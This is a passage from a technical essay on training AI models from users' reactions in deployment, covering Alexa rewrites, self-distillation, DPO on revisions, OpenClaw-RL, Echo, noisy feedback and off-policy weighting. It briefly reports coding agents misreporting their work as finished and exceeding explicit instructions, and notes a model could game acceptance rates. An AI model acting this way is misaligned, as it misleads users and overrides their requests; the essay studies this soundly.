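where $P^{(n)}(t \mid s)$ is the probability that a customer who said *s* would be saying *t* after *n* more attempts. It didn't retrain a neural network. It updated a table of replacements every day.

Amazon ran an A/B test on real customers for more than two weeks, comparing these replacements with no replacements. The replacements reduced failures by over 30 percent (p < 0.001). Three months after the launch, about 12 replacements significantly helped customers for every one that significantly harmed them.

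*Learning from Dialogue after Deployment* (Hancock, Bordes and colleagues, 2019) describes a chatbot that estimated how satisfied its partner was. If the partner seemed satisfied, their next message became an example for the chatbot to imitate. If not, the chatbot apologised, asked what it should have said, and was later trained to predict the answer. Crowdworkers provided 60,000 examples of each kind. Adding these to the training data improved the chatbot's performance, even when that data already included all 131,438 examples from conversations between people.

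Imitating the user works for small talk because both sides have the same role, but a coding agent that imitated programmers' messages would learn to report bugs instead of fixing them.

Meta went beyond paid testers in 2022 by putting a chatbot on a public web page. *BlenderBot 3* (Shuster, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes the system and a plan to train on the conversations later. *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (2023) reports that Meta fine-tuned the model on this data and that it then did better than the original in human evaluations, though problems remained.

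### Rescoring an answer after the reply

A modern language model can usually read a complaint and revise its answer without any retraining. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, turn this ability into a training signal. After the user replies, the training program adds the reply to the model's prompt and computes how likely the model would now be to write each token of its original answer. The signal for token *i* is the change in its log-probability:

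$$A_i = \log p_i^{\text{after}} - \log p_i^{\text{before}}.$$

Here $p_i^{\text{before}}$ is the token's probability given only the conversation and the part of the answer that precedes it, and $p_i^{\text{after}}$ is its probability when the prompt also contains the user's reply.

Suppose the coding agent stores prices in whole cents but also rounds the total at the end. The programmer replies that whole cents are right but the final rounding should be removed. The token that introduced whole cents originally had a probability of 0.05, which rises to 0.20 when the reply is added to the model's context. Its signal is log(0.20/0.05) = log 4 ≈ 1.39, so training makes it more likely. The token that began the rounding falls from 0.40 to 0.10, which gives a signal of −1.39, so training makes it less likely. A thumbs-down on the whole answer would have made both tokens less likely.

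The update is the policy gradient that Cursor uses for Tab, with $A_i$ in place of the reward. On average, it moves the model towards the version of itself that has seen the reply, which is why the method is called self-distillation. If it works, the model will eventually avoid the extra rounding without anyone complaining. Kleine Buening and colleagues also show that, under idealised assumptions about how users reply and how the model interprets their replies, the signal for a whole answer equals the user's hidden reward minus a normalising term.

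The training data came from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. One run used 14,000 conversations from a subset chosen for signs of feedback, and another used 14,000 chosen at random. The table shows the results for Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters.

| Benchmark | Before training | Conversations with feedback | Random conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
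| AlpacaEval 2.0 (a judge model's preferences) | 49.3 | 51.9 | 50.7 |
| IFEval (following exact instructions) | 83.9 | 85.0 | 84.5 |
| Arena-Hard v2, maths and coding | 14.0 | 15.5 | 13.4 |
| Arena-Hard v2, creative writing | 13.7 | 16.2 | 14.0 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 62.5 | 63.3 | 62.4 |

The improvements are consistent but small when the conversations are selected, and they mostly disappear when the conversations are random. A version with 4 billion parameters gained much more on AlpacaEval, from 37.9 to 46.1, but its score for maths and coding fell from 9.0 to 7.8. Kleine Buening and colleagues suggest that the signal is weaker or less stable when the model is worse at interpreting replies.

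The users in these logs were real, but they were replying to GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. Qwen rescored answers it hadn't written, so the data was off-policy, and no user talked to the trained model. The experiments on adapting to one person did use the model's own answers, but with simulated users. In one of them, Qwen3-8B simulated a user who liked short, casual answers and also judged the results. After 50 interactions, it chose the trained 4-billion-parameter model's answers over the original's more than 85 percent of the time. The model adapted quickly, but Mirtaheri and colleagues found that a similar method did slightly worse than no learning on their streams of tasks, so this approach may suit style better than harder skills.

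### Meta's rewritten answers

Another option is to have the model write a better answer and learn from the difference. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, give a model its original answer $y^-$ and the user's follow-up, and have it write a revision $y^+$. They then use direct preference optimisation, which maximises

$$\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-)}\right]\right).$$

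The function σ is the logistic curve, β controls how sharply the model learns the preference, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model from before training. The expression grows as the revision becomes more likely and the original less likely, relative to that copy. Both probabilities depend on the conversation and on a short description of preferences that a language model writes from the user's earlier conversations.

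Jin and colleagues also used WildChat, in which about 27 percent of user messages retried a request and gave some feedback. To avoid training on OpenAI's outputs, they replaced ChatGPT's answers with ones written by Meta's Llama 3.1, with 8 billion parameters. As a result, real users' follow-ups appeared to criticise answers those users had never seen. If ChatGPT's draft of an email was too casual and Llama's was already formal, a request for a more formal tone would mislead the model being trained.

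A judge model, OpenAI's o3, compared the new model's answers with ChatGPT's original ones:

| Model | Preferred to ChatGPT's answer |
|---|---|
| Llama before training | 32.5% |
| Trained on new answers written without the user's feedback | 46.3% |
| Trained on revisions that used the feedback | 52.0% |

About 14 points of the 19.5-point gain therefore came from having the model write fresh answers, keeping the good ones and training on them, without using the reply. Using the reply added nearly 6 points, which is useful but much less than the total gain. In a separate check, ten people preferred the fully trained model to the original Llama 72.6 percent of the time, but they didn't compare it with the version trained without feedback.

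Selecting good answers also matters a great deal. A reward model discarded any revision it scored below the original, and another filter removed other poor examples. Without this filtering, the gain in the judge's ratings fell from 23.4 points to 2.5.

Jin and colleagues had no collection of real conversations for reasoning, so they simulated users who said which step of a solution was wrong but not how to fix it. Training on the revised solutions raised average accuracy on four benchmarks from 26.5 to 31.8 percent. The simulated users used human annotations of each step to locate the errors, so their feedback was probably more reliable than a typical user's.

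### Votes and hints in OpenClaw-RL

Neither of these experiments on logged conversations trained a model while people were using it. *OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system designed to do this with OpenClaw, a personal agent. The user's device sends requests to a server, which runs the model, scores its earlier actions and trains it in the background while the user keeps working.

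A second language model, the judge, scores each action based on what followed, such as the user's reply or the output of a command. It votes +1, −1 or 0 several times, and the majority vote becomes the reward. If the reply contains a correction, the judge also writes a short hint. For example, "thanks, looks good" would produce only a vote, whereas a complaint that the agent should have checked the file first would also produce a hint.

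The training program then adds the hint to the original prompt and compares the model's token probabilities with and without it, much as in hindsight self-distillation. The combined loss for each token is

$$\mathcal{L}_i = w_{\text{vote}}\,\mathcal{L}_i^{\text{vote}} + w_{\text{hint}}\,\mathcal{L}_i^{\text{hint}},$$

with both weights normally set to 1. Votes are available for every scored action, while hints are rarer but contain more information about what to change.

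Some hints change the probabilities so much that they make training unstable. Wang and colleagues therefore cap each change in log-probability. The cap was 1 in the experiments with personal agents, so the change of 1.39 in the checkout example would count as 1. When the judge has written several hints, the program chooses the one that changes the model's most likely tokens least. In a test with a larger model, choosing hints at random made the combined method about as slow as using votes alone.

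To test the system, Wang and colleagues had a language model play three users: a student who didn't want homework answers to look AI-written, a teaching assistant who wanted grading comments of at least 100 tokens, and a teacher who wanted friendly remarks. The users never stated these preferences in their first message, but they could ask for changes later in the session. The researchers considered a preference learned once the agent's first answer met it in three sessions in a row. The table shows the average number of sessions this took.

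| Method | One model shared by all three users | A separate model for each user |
|---|---|---|
| Votes and hints | 10.3 | 15.0 |
| Votes only | 14.1 | 21.1 |
| Hints only | 29.7 | 29.4 |
| Mem0, a memory tool | 14.5 | 15.1 |
| Cognee, a memory tool | 14.9 | 15.1 |

Wang and colleagues emphasise the figure of 10.3 sessions, though the results for the three users average 10.4. This figure applies only to the shared model. When each user had a separate model, training the weights was no faster than saving notes with a memory tool.

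Sharing may have helped because the three preferences were compatible and the model could learn from everyone's sessions. Real users disagree more. Jin and colleagues found that 36 percent of 5,000 WildChat users preferred concise answers and 50 percent preferred expansive ones. No single default length suits both groups, so a shared model would still need some information about who is asking. The OpenClaw-RL experiment included no real users, and its preferences were simple enough to check by looking for bold text, counting tokens or searching for warm phrases.

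### From experience to written lessons

A model can also combine notes with weight updates. In Online Experiential Learning, which Dong and colleagues tested on Frozen Lake and Sokoban, the model writes down what it has learned and then trains on it. It reads the transcript of each game along with its existing list of lessons, then adds one or two general lessons about the rules or strategy. It does this for up to 50 games.

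The training program then gives the lessons to a frozen copy of the model and trains the model, without the lessons, to match the copy's token probabilities on positions from other games. Afterwards the model can play without the lessons. Its new games can be used to produce more lessons for another round, and no step requires a numerical reward.

In the first round on Sokoban, a model with 4 billion parameters solved 7.5 percent of puzzles with no experience to draw on. It solved 10.9 percent with raw transcripts in its context, but only 7.8 percent after training on them. With lessons instead of transcripts, it solved 18.2 percent in context and 21.4 percent after training. The lessons were probably more useful because they left out most of the moves in each game and kept the rules that also applied to other puzzles.

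On Frozen Lake, a model with 1.7 billion parameters improved more by training on its own lessons than on the larger model's. Its score rose from 7.3 to 31.1 percent with its own lessons, but only to 22.7 percent with the larger model's. Dong and colleagues think the larger model's lessons may describe strategies that the smaller one can't carry out.

These experiments had no users, and the games reported accurately whether the player had hit a wall or fallen into a hole. A list of lessons from real conversations would be less reliable, because it could record one customer's taste as a general rule. But people can read the list before training begins, which they can't do with a change to billions of weights.

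### The code that programmers keep

*Echo* (Dong, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a separate project from Online Experiential Learning, is the only recent method with published results from live users. It studied CodeBuddy, a coding assistant with over 10,000 daily users at Tencent Cloud, and treats the programmer's final code as the user's reply to a suggestion. When CodeBuddy suggests code at the cursor, Echo records the text on either side. Once the programmer edits that text or moves to another file, Echo takes whatever code is now between the two recorded passages as the suggestion CodeBuddy should have made.

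The programmer may have written fifty lines there by then, far more than one suggestion should contain. A language model therefore cuts the code down to the next logical piece, and another checks it for errors, passwords and other problems. Some training examples have an empty gap, so the model also learns when to suggest nothing. Finally, the model learns to reproduce the selected code through ordinary supervised learning. Most experiments used 50,000 examples, less than 2 percent of the requests CodeBuddy would receive in a day.

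The baseline was the same kind of model trained only on fixed human-written data. Over five months, the share of suggestions that programmers accepted rose from 25.7 to 35.7 percent, and the share of their code that came from the model rose from 35.2 to 38.3 percent. Because the second share also rose, CodeBuddy probably didn't improve its acceptance rate just by making fewer suggestions. Users outside the company accepted 37.6 percent of its suggestions, compared with 25.0 percent for the baseline.

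Dong, Liang and colleagues used A/B tests to help choose the mixture of training data, but they don't describe a randomised comparison for the five-month increase. Changes to the product or in how people used it could explain part of the increase. The team also kept improving the pipeline during those months, so the increase doesn't show that a fixed method kept getting better as it collected more experience.

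Echo is also further from Silver and Sutton's proposal than its use of live data suggests, because its training target is code that a person wrote or approved. The model can learn a company's private conventions from this code, which no public dataset contains, but it is never rewarded for finding a better solution than the programmer's. Dong, Liang and colleagues acknowledge that the final code may be a quick workaround.

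### When the reply means something else

A system that learns from a user's next message can mistake a change of mind for a correction. Alexa, for example, learned to replace requests for Lil Wayne's album Carter Five with requests for Carter Four. Ponnusamy and colleagues think that the first request had often failed during part of the period they studied, so customers settled for something similar. Replacing requests also makes it harder to tell whether a complaint is about the original request or the replacement. *Self-Aware Feedback-Based Self-Learning in Large-Scale Conversational AI* (2022) describes a change to the Alexa model meant to address this problem.

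Longer conversations have the same ambiguity. *UPSHIFT* (2026), which also learns preferences from users' follow-ups, assumes only that feedback leads to a more satisfying answer on average. In a particular conversation, the model may misunderstand the feedback, or the user may change goals or move on to the next part of the task. If the programmer asks the agent to add a discount field after the checkout fix, a judge could take this as a sign that the fix was incomplete or that it worked.

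Occasional random errors by the judge do limited damage. If it reverses a fraction ε of its +1 and −1 votes at random, the average vote shrinks by a factor of 1 − 2ε. With one vote in five reversed, the model still receives 60 percent of the signal, and more data can make up for the rest. But if the judge classifies every request for an additional feature as a complaint, more data will only strengthen the model's tendency to add features nobody asked for. A majority vote over several judgments doesn't help either, because the same judge tends to repeat its mistake.

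Hindsight self-distillation has no separate judge, so the model must interpret the reply itself. If it doesn't understand why whole cents matter, the programmer's complaint will hardly change its token probabilities, so it will learn little from the correction it most needs. A stronger judge might help in such cases. Wang and colleagues tried one with twice as many parameters and found almost no difference, but their simulated users complained about formatting, length and tone, which even a small model can understand.

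## How much does a user's reaction reveal about quality?

Even a judge that interpreted every reply correctly would measure only how the user reacted. People can be happy with bad work and annoyed by good work, so a reward based on their reactions has errors even when the model does nothing to influence them.

### Five reactions compared

Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, studied the heart emojis people leave on replies from Meta's AI assistant. *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* (2026) gives acceptance figures for JetBrains, which makes code editors. Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-chat*, collected almost 18,000 coding-agent sessions from open-source developers who agreed to publish their logs. They then matched the agents' code with what the developers later committed. *Purchase Advice and Observable Buyer Responses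 in Real AI Conversations* (2026) looks at 67 cases in which someone asked an AI what to buy.

| Reaction | How often | How soon | What else could cause it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart or thumbs-up | Hearts on about 0.1% of messages from Meta's assistant | Usually at once | A friendly tone or a goodbye |
| Accepting a suggestion | About 30% of those JetBrains shows | Within seconds | Habit, or a plan to check it later |
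| Keeping an edit | 59.4% of agents' code reached a commit in Baumann and colleagues' sessions | Hours to months | Nobody has looked at it |
| Dissatisfied reply | After about 46% of prompts in the same sessions | The user's next message | A change of mind, or personal taste |
| Reporting a completed task | In none of the 67 purchase cases | Days later, if ever | Low standards, or trust in the agent's own report |

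Hearts are rare and come from an unusual selection of conversations. Han and colleagues found them mostly where people were bonding with the AI, asking for recommendations or working on personal writing, and often at the end of a chat. They chose hearts partly because users who give them tend to come back. Users whose share of hearts on the first day was 10 percentage points higher had 8 percent higher odds of still being active in the second week. This doesn't show that the responses were good, since people also come back to assistants that are pleasant but wrong.

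A model was trained to predict whether users would send the assistant a heart in response to a reply. Across ten versions of the assistant, its average prediction had a correlation of 0.95 with the rate of hearts in live tests. This is good evidence that developers can predict the reaction, but it doesn't show that the reaction measures quality. The model sometimes gave low scores to valid refusals, because users rarely send a heart to an assistant that refuses their request.

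### Why people accept suggestions

A programmer can have good reason to accept a wrong suggestion. If typing ten lines would take a minute and correcting the suggested ones would take only twenty seconds, accepting them saves time, and the log records the acceptance as a success. *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* cites earlier research in which developers often accepted code and put off checking it.

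Acceptance also depends on who receives the suggestion. *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (2026) reports that suggestions were more likely to be accepted when the developer or project had a history of higher acceptance. An A/B test can control for this by assigning developers at random, so that both versions get a similar mix. Training is more vulnerable to this bias, since a suggestion can be rewarded partly because it went to someone who accepts most suggestions.

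### Whether the code lasts

Persistence should be a better measure of quality because it gives the programmer time to find mistakes, but it can still favour less secure code. Baumann and colleagues provide one of the few checks against something other than users' behaviour. They ran Semgrep, an automated security scanner, on the code before and after each commit. In sessions where the agent wrote more than 99 percent of the committed code, users kept 65.0 percent of what it produced, and the commits introduced 0.47 vulnerabilities per thousand lines. Where people and agents wrote the code together, users kept 55.9 percent of what the agent produced, and the commits introduced 0.15 vulnerabilities per thousand lines. A reward for persistence would have favoured the first group, which introduced vulnerabilities at about three times the rate of the second.

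Baumann and colleagues say users may have kept more code because it suited them better or because they scrutinized it less. The scanner's results fit the second explanation, but a scanner can raise false alarms, and the two groups may have been building different kinds of software.

*Will It Survive?* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) followed 648,959 lines of reviewed code that agents and people had added to 215 open-source repositories. Developers didn't change the agents' lines any sooner than the human ones, which is reassuring. However, only about 36 percent of the commits that changed agents' code were bug fixes, and slightly more were improvements or new features. A file's size and recent history were also better predictors of whether someone would change it than the code itself was. A flawed line in a script nobody edits may therefore last longer than a good line in a checkout page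 that developers revise every week.

Among the lines that did change, the median time to the first change was about 40 days. A company releasing a checkpoint every five hours, as Cursor can, would release 192 of them in that time, so waiting for this evidence would mean training on old data. If the company checks after a day instead, it will mostly catch the mistakes that programmers notice quickly.

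Other studies of merged code have reached conflicting conclusions. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026), a follow-up study, analysed the data in 88 ways to find out why. The results for Devin, the most autonomous of the agents, depended heavily on the statistical method. When the researchers treated every line as independent, 15 of 22 comparisons across repositories suggested that developers changed Devin's code sooner than human code. When they accounted for lines in the same repository tending to change together, only 3 did, no more than when they shuffled the labels. For the other agents, mostly GitHub Copilot, almost every analysis found an effect in the same direction, though its size varied.

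### Complaints and silence

Users often complain even when the work goes well. Developers in SWE-chat pushed back after nearly half of their prompts, yet a language model rated 87.5 percent of the sessions at 50 or more out of 100 for success, and human raters gave similar scores to a sample of them. Many corrections seem to be an ordinary part of getting an agent to do what someone wants.

Developers also need a reliable way to find users' complaints in the logs. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.4 searched 20,574 coding sessions and reported 29,896 complaints, but only 53.9 percent passed a second check by the same model. One common error was to report something GPT-5.4 considered bad practice when the user hadn't objected. Experts judged 93 percent of the complaints that passed to be genuine. Without the second check, a company could penalise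 its model for nearly 14,000 complaints without good evidence that anyone had made them.

Most failures don't produce a complaint at all. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, analysed 100,000 interactions from WildChat and found no overt sign of a problem from the user in 79 percent of the failures. To see how little silence reveals, suppose that one conversation in five fails, and that 95 percent of the users whose conversations succeed don't complain either. The share of silent conversations that failed is then

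$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.79}{0.2 \times 0.79 + 0.8 \times 0.95} \approx 0.17.$$

Hearing nothing from the user has lowered the chance of failure only from 20 to 17 percent.

The end of a conversation is just as ambiguous. In 49 of the 67 purchase cases, the user never returned to the subject. They may have bought what the AI recommended, bought something else or lost interest. *Should I Give Up Now?* (2024) reports that 17 of the 26 software developers it questioned had wanted to stop using ChatGPT at some point, and some had finished the task by themselves. In a log, a developer who gave up can look the same as one who got the answer and left.

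Asking people what they wanted helps, though it takes more of their time. In *MonitrLLM* (Ojewale, Encarnación and colleagues, 2026), 26 students recorded the purpose of their ChatGPT conversations and how each one turned out. Average satisfaction was 4.19 out of 5, yet 23.1 percent of the conversations failed. Conversations with follow-up messages failed 2.5 times as often as single exchanges, so a company that rewards long conversations as a sign of interest may be rewarding ones in which users had trouble. The pilot was small, and the students chose what to report. The researchers also counted failures partly from low ratings, so satisfaction and failure aren't fully independent measures.

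### Whether complaints improve the next answer

Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, are sceptical about training on what users say. Where a user had complained, they had a strong model answer again, both from scratch and after reading the complaint. A reward model preferred the answer that used the complaint only 19 percent of the time, or 48 percent when the reward model could also read the complaint. Training on such answers helped with short questions but not with longer, more complex ones. Praise was also an unreliable sign of quality, since some of it came from users encouraging a model that had agreed to a harmful request.

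Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) argue in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* that evaluations can miss the benefits of user feedback. They planted errors in good answers, for example by deleting the condition from a database command so that it erased every account instead of only the inactive ones. Feedback raised the share of errors fixed from 42.7 to 77.9 percent for a small model and from 86.3 to 95.6 percent for a larger one. But when the larger model fixed an error only with feedback, a strong judge model preferred the corrected answer just 54.6 percent of the time.

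This is a serious problem for earlier experiments that relied on such judges. For instance, the gain of nearly 6 points that Jin and colleagues got from using replies may be an underestimate. But the feedback in the planted-error test came from the model that had planted the errors, so it was accurate by design, while real complaints are messier. Repeating the test on real conversations again produced large gains, but there the automatic check for whether an answer had fixed the problem agreed poorly with human annotators (a kappa of 0.24, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). A model also judged that only 47.9 percent of real complaints should apply to everyone asking the same question. For example, if one user asks for a pasta recipe and then wants it vegan, that doesn't mean the model should give everyone a vegan recipe.

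Accurate feedback helps a model fix an answer, but it is less certain that a user's comments are accurate feedback for everyone else.

### How many observations noise requires

An invented example shows the cost of noise. Suppose that 30 percent of an agent's edits persist, and that a new version raises this by 2.28 percent in relative terms, to 30.68 percent. (The increase matches Cursor's result for persistence, but the baseline is invented.) For an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the 5 percent significance level, each arm of an A/B test needs about

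$$n \approx \frac{16\,p(1-p)}{\delta^2} = \frac{16 \times 0.3 \times 0.7}{0.00684^2} \approx 72{,}000$$

observations. Here *p* is the baseline and δ the difference to detect. The 16 is a rounded value of 2(1.96 + 0.84)², in which 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the power.

If the log also reverses one in five outcomes, the observed difference shrinks by 40 percent and each arm needs about 224,000 observations. Detecting the same relative rise in a rare reaction, such as hearts with a baseline of 0.1 percent, would take about 31 million messages per arm.

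These figures assume that observations are independent, and the same assumption made some of the Devin comparisons misleading. If each user contributes 50 edits and outcomes from the same user have a correlation of only 0.05, the required sample size grows by a factor of 1 + 49 × 0.05 = 3.45, from 72,000 to about 248,000.

A code completion tool can collect a large sample of user reactions. CodeBuddy's users at Tencent make an average of 273 requests each per day, or about 2.7 million in total, according to Dong and colleagues in their account of Echo. But no sample, however large, can show whether edits persist because they are good or because nobody reads them.

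### One verdict for hundreds of actions

An agent that works for an hour may take hundreds of actions before the user reacts. Deciding which of them deserve the credit or blame is the credit assignment problem. In the simplest form of policy gradient, every action in the task gets the same reward:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\Big[R \sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_i \mid h_i)\Big],$$

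where $h_i$ is everything the agent had seen before action $a_i$. Suppose the coding agent takes 200 actions on the checkout bug. At the twelfth it decides to round the total at the end, and the programmer rejects the result. Training then makes all 200 actions less likely, including the sensible ones. Over many tasks the sensible actions recover, because they also appear in successful attempts.

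The number of tasks this takes grows with the number of actions in each one. As a simplification, suppose that each action adds an independent amount to the verdict, with variance σ². The verdict on a task with *n* actions then has variance *n*σ², and detecting that one kind of choice changes the verdict by *d* takes about 16*n*σ²/*d*² tasks with that choice and as many without it. With 200 actions per task, that is 200 times as many tasks as if someone had judged each choice separately.

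A written reply can help narrow down which action caused the user's reaction. If a programmer complains about rounding, the training program can look for the action that introduced it, much as Kleine Buening and colleagues look for the relevant tokens in a single answer. Tracing the cause becomes harder over longer periods because other people change the code too. Echo follows edits for minutes or hours, and Dong and colleagues say that how to work out which suggestion led to the final code after days or weeks is an unsolved problem.

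### Would longer tasks bring clearer feedback?

Jackson and colleagues expect longer tasks to bring rarer but clearer feedback, but they haven't published a test of this. It is plausible that a programmer can judge a working checkout page more easily than a half-finished edit, but the gain in clarity would have to be large to make up for the rarer feedback. Suppose a user would react to 20 edits in the time the agent takes to finish one long task, and a fifth of those reactions are wrong at random. If good and bad results are about equally common, each reaction carries roughly (1 − 2 × 0.2)² = 0.36 times as much information as a perfect one. The 20 reactions together then carry about as much information as seven perfect verdicts, while the long task supplies only one verdict.

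If the errors are systematic, as when programmers approve edits without reading them, 20 approvals are no more informative about quality than one, and a single careful check of the finished page could be more informative than all of them. Jackson and colleagues' expectation therefore depends on users examining finished work more carefully than edits.

The available evidence casts doubt on how much a user's reaction reveals about quality. In SWE-chat, users kept more of the code when the agent had written nearly all of it, although that code had more vulnerabilities. Agents can also mislead users. In 22.6 percent of the complaints that Tang and colleagues analysed, the agent had misreported the state of its own work, for example by calling it finished too early. Those complaints include only the cases that developers noticed, and a user who returns after three hours and reads only the agent's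 summary would probably notice fewer. A proper test would compare reactions to single edits with reactions to finished tasks on the same work, but none of these studies did this.

Longer tasks also make the sample sizes harder to reach. A company with 50 programmers who each give an agent five long tasks a day would need 576 working days to collect 72,000 verdicts for each of two versions.

### What a test suite measures instead

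A test suite avoids many of these difficulties. Developers can run the same 500 tasks on both versions, repeat them until chance has little effect, and get the results without waiting for anyone to react. The results don't depend on a programmer's habits, and a failed test often points to the part of the code that is wrong.

However, the result is precise only about those 500 tasks and the properties their author thought to check. The most common specific request in SWE-chat was for help understanding existing code, at 18.2 percent of prompts, compared with 12.1 percent for writing new code. It is hard to write a test for whether an explanation helped. Dong and colleagues similarly criticize public benchmarks for omitting a company's private rules and software. But they go too far in calling acceptance rates "un-gamifiable", since a model could raise its rate by suggesting little except closing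 brackets.

Users also object to work that would pass a test. The largest group of complaints that Tang and colleagues found, 38.3 percent of the total, was about agents breaking explicit instructions. One developer wanted a minimal change to let a single database column hold empty values, and the agent turned it into a full migration workflow. A test that tried to store an empty value would probably have passed, and only the developer's reply showed that the agent had done too much. Conversely, the scanner in SWE-chat, which applied the same rules to every commit, found vulnerabilities in code that the developers had decided to keep.

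## How do deployment logs bias the model trained on them?

A test suite can score any answer to a request, but a deployment log records the user's reaction only to the answer the model gave. Any useful policy also matches its answers to the requests, so different kinds of request get different answers.

Suppose an agent has two styles of fixing bugs. In style A it edits the code immediately, and in style B it first writes a test that reproduces the bug. The log covers 1,000 easy tasks and 1,000 hard ones. The old policy used A on 90 percent of the easy tasks and 10 percent of the hard ones, and used B on the rest.

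| Tasks | Fixes in style A | Accepted | Fixes in style B | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 900 | 720 (80%) | 100 | 90 (90%) |
| Hard | 100 | 20 (20%) | 900 | 270 (30%) |
| All | 1,000 | 740 (74%) | 1,000 | 360 (36%) |

Programmers accepted B more often on both easy and hard tasks, but A's overall acceptance rate is twice as high because the old policy mostly used A on easy tasks, where almost anything would work. A model trained to prefer the style with the higher overall rate would therefore learn the worse one. It might avoid this mistake if it could distinguish easy tasks from hard ones, but it often can't tell from a request how hard the task will be.

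### Weighting records by their propensity

Developers can correct the comparison if the system recorded the propensity of each choice. The old policy used B on an easy task with probability 0.1, so each of those records has to stand for ten easy tasks. Dividing every accepted fix by its propensity gives an estimate of how often programmers would accept B if the agent always used it:

$$\frac{90/0.1 + 270/0.9}{2000} = \frac{900 + 300}{2000} = 60\%.$$

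The same calculation for A gives (720/0.9 + 20/0.1)/2000 = 50 percent, so B is now ahead.

The general formula estimates the average reward of a new policy π from *n* records that an old policy β produced:

$$\hat V(\pi) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\pi(a_i \mid x_i)}{\beta(a_i \mid x_i)}\, r_i.$$

Here $x_i$ is the situation, $a_i$ the action and $r_i$ the reward. If β chooses an action half as often, that action appears half as often in the log but gets twice the weight, so the two effects cancel on average.

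This works only if the old policy had some chance of taking every action the new one might take, and if the recorded propensities are correct. The record must also include everything that affects both the choice of action and the reward. Finally, users must react to an action the same way after the new policy's release as they did before.

The requirement about missing information fails when users choose the model themselves. Programmers may save an expensive model for their hardest bugs and judge its work more strictly. *The Partial Testimony of Logs* (Jin and Syrgkanis, 2026) proves that a small randomised experiment is enough for a valid comparison if developers can also replay saved requests through the candidate models. The large log of users' own choices then only makes the estimate more precise.

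Small propensities also make the estimate vary widely from one log to another. Suppose the old policy had used style B on one easy task in a thousand, and the log covers 1,000 easy tasks. The log would contain about one fix in style B, with a weight of 1,000. The estimated acceptance rate would be 0 percent if programmers accepted no such fixes, 100 percent if they accepted one, and 200 percent if they accepted two. The estimate would average the correct 90 percent over many such logs, but it would be zero in about 41 percent of them.

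Developers often cap the weights, which is called clipping. This makes the estimate less noisy but brings back some of the bias. In the original example, a cap of 5 lowers the estimate for A to 45 percent and the estimate for B to 37.5 percent, so A looks better again. Any cap below about 7 makes A look better than B.

A doubly robust estimate begins with a model $\hat q$ that predicts the reward for every action, including those the old policy didn't take. It uses the weights only to correct the model's errors:

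$$\hat V_{\text{DR}}(\pi) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\hat q(x_i, \pi) + \frac{\pi(a_i \mid x_i)}{\beta(a_i \mid x_i)}\big(r_i - \hat q(x_i, a_i)\big)\right],$$

where $\hat q(x_i, \pi)$ is the predicted average reward if π made the choice. Suppose the model predicts that programmers will accept B on 80 percent of easy tasks and 30 percent of hard ones, which averages 55 percent. The log contains 90 accepted fixes in style B on easy tasks where the model predicted 80. The ten extra acceptances, each with a weight of 10, add 100/2000 = 5 points and bring the estimate to the correct 60 percent.

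The estimate is right on average if either the predictions or the propensities are right. It is also usually less noisy, because prediction errors tend to be smaller than the rewards. Subtracting a well-chosen constant from every reward can also reduce noise. *Safe, Efficient, and Robust Reinforcement Learning for Ranking and Diffusion Models* (2025) derives the constant that minimises the noise and reports lower errors than a doubly robust estimate in simulated recommendation tasks.

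### Two hundred choices in one task

An agent that takes 200 actions to fix a bug has made 200 choices, each with its own propensity. Gazi and colleagues write the probability of a whole history as a product in which some factors describe the policy's choices and others describe how the environment responds. When developers divide the new policy's probability by the old one's, the environment's factors cancel, so nobody has to model how programmers behave. The weight for the whole task is

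$$w = \prod_{t=1}^{200} \frac{\pi(a_t \mid h_t)}{\beta(a_t \mid h_t)},$$

where $h_t$ is everything that happened before action $a_t$.

Small differences between the old and new policies compound with each step. Suppose the old policy chose between two actions with equal probability at every step, and the new one chooses between them 60 to 40. By a common rule of thumb, *n* records with weights *w* are worth about $n/\mathbb{E}[w^2]$ ordinary ones. Each choice multiplies $\mathbb{E}[w^2]$ by 0.6²/0.5 + 0.4²/0.5 = 1.04. After 20 choices $\mathbb{E}[w^2]$ is about 2.2, which is tolerable, but after 200 it is about 2,550, and a log of 100,000 tasks is worth only about 39 ordinary ones. Even a single answer from a language model has this problem, because the model chooses it one token at a time.

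*Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* (Chen, Beutel and colleagues, 2018) addresses the same difficulty at YouTube, where the recommender chose from millions of videos. It keeps the ratio for the current recommendation and drops the ratios for later ones, which makes the result slightly biased but much less noisy than multiplying all the ratios. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026) instead multiplies the ratios over several steps.

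Chen and colleagues at YouTube couldn't record the true propensities either. Several recommenders had contributed to the log, many of them outside the team's control, and some always made the same choice in the same situation. The team therefore trained an extra part of its network to predict what this mixture of recommenders would have shown, and errors in that prediction cause errors in the weights.

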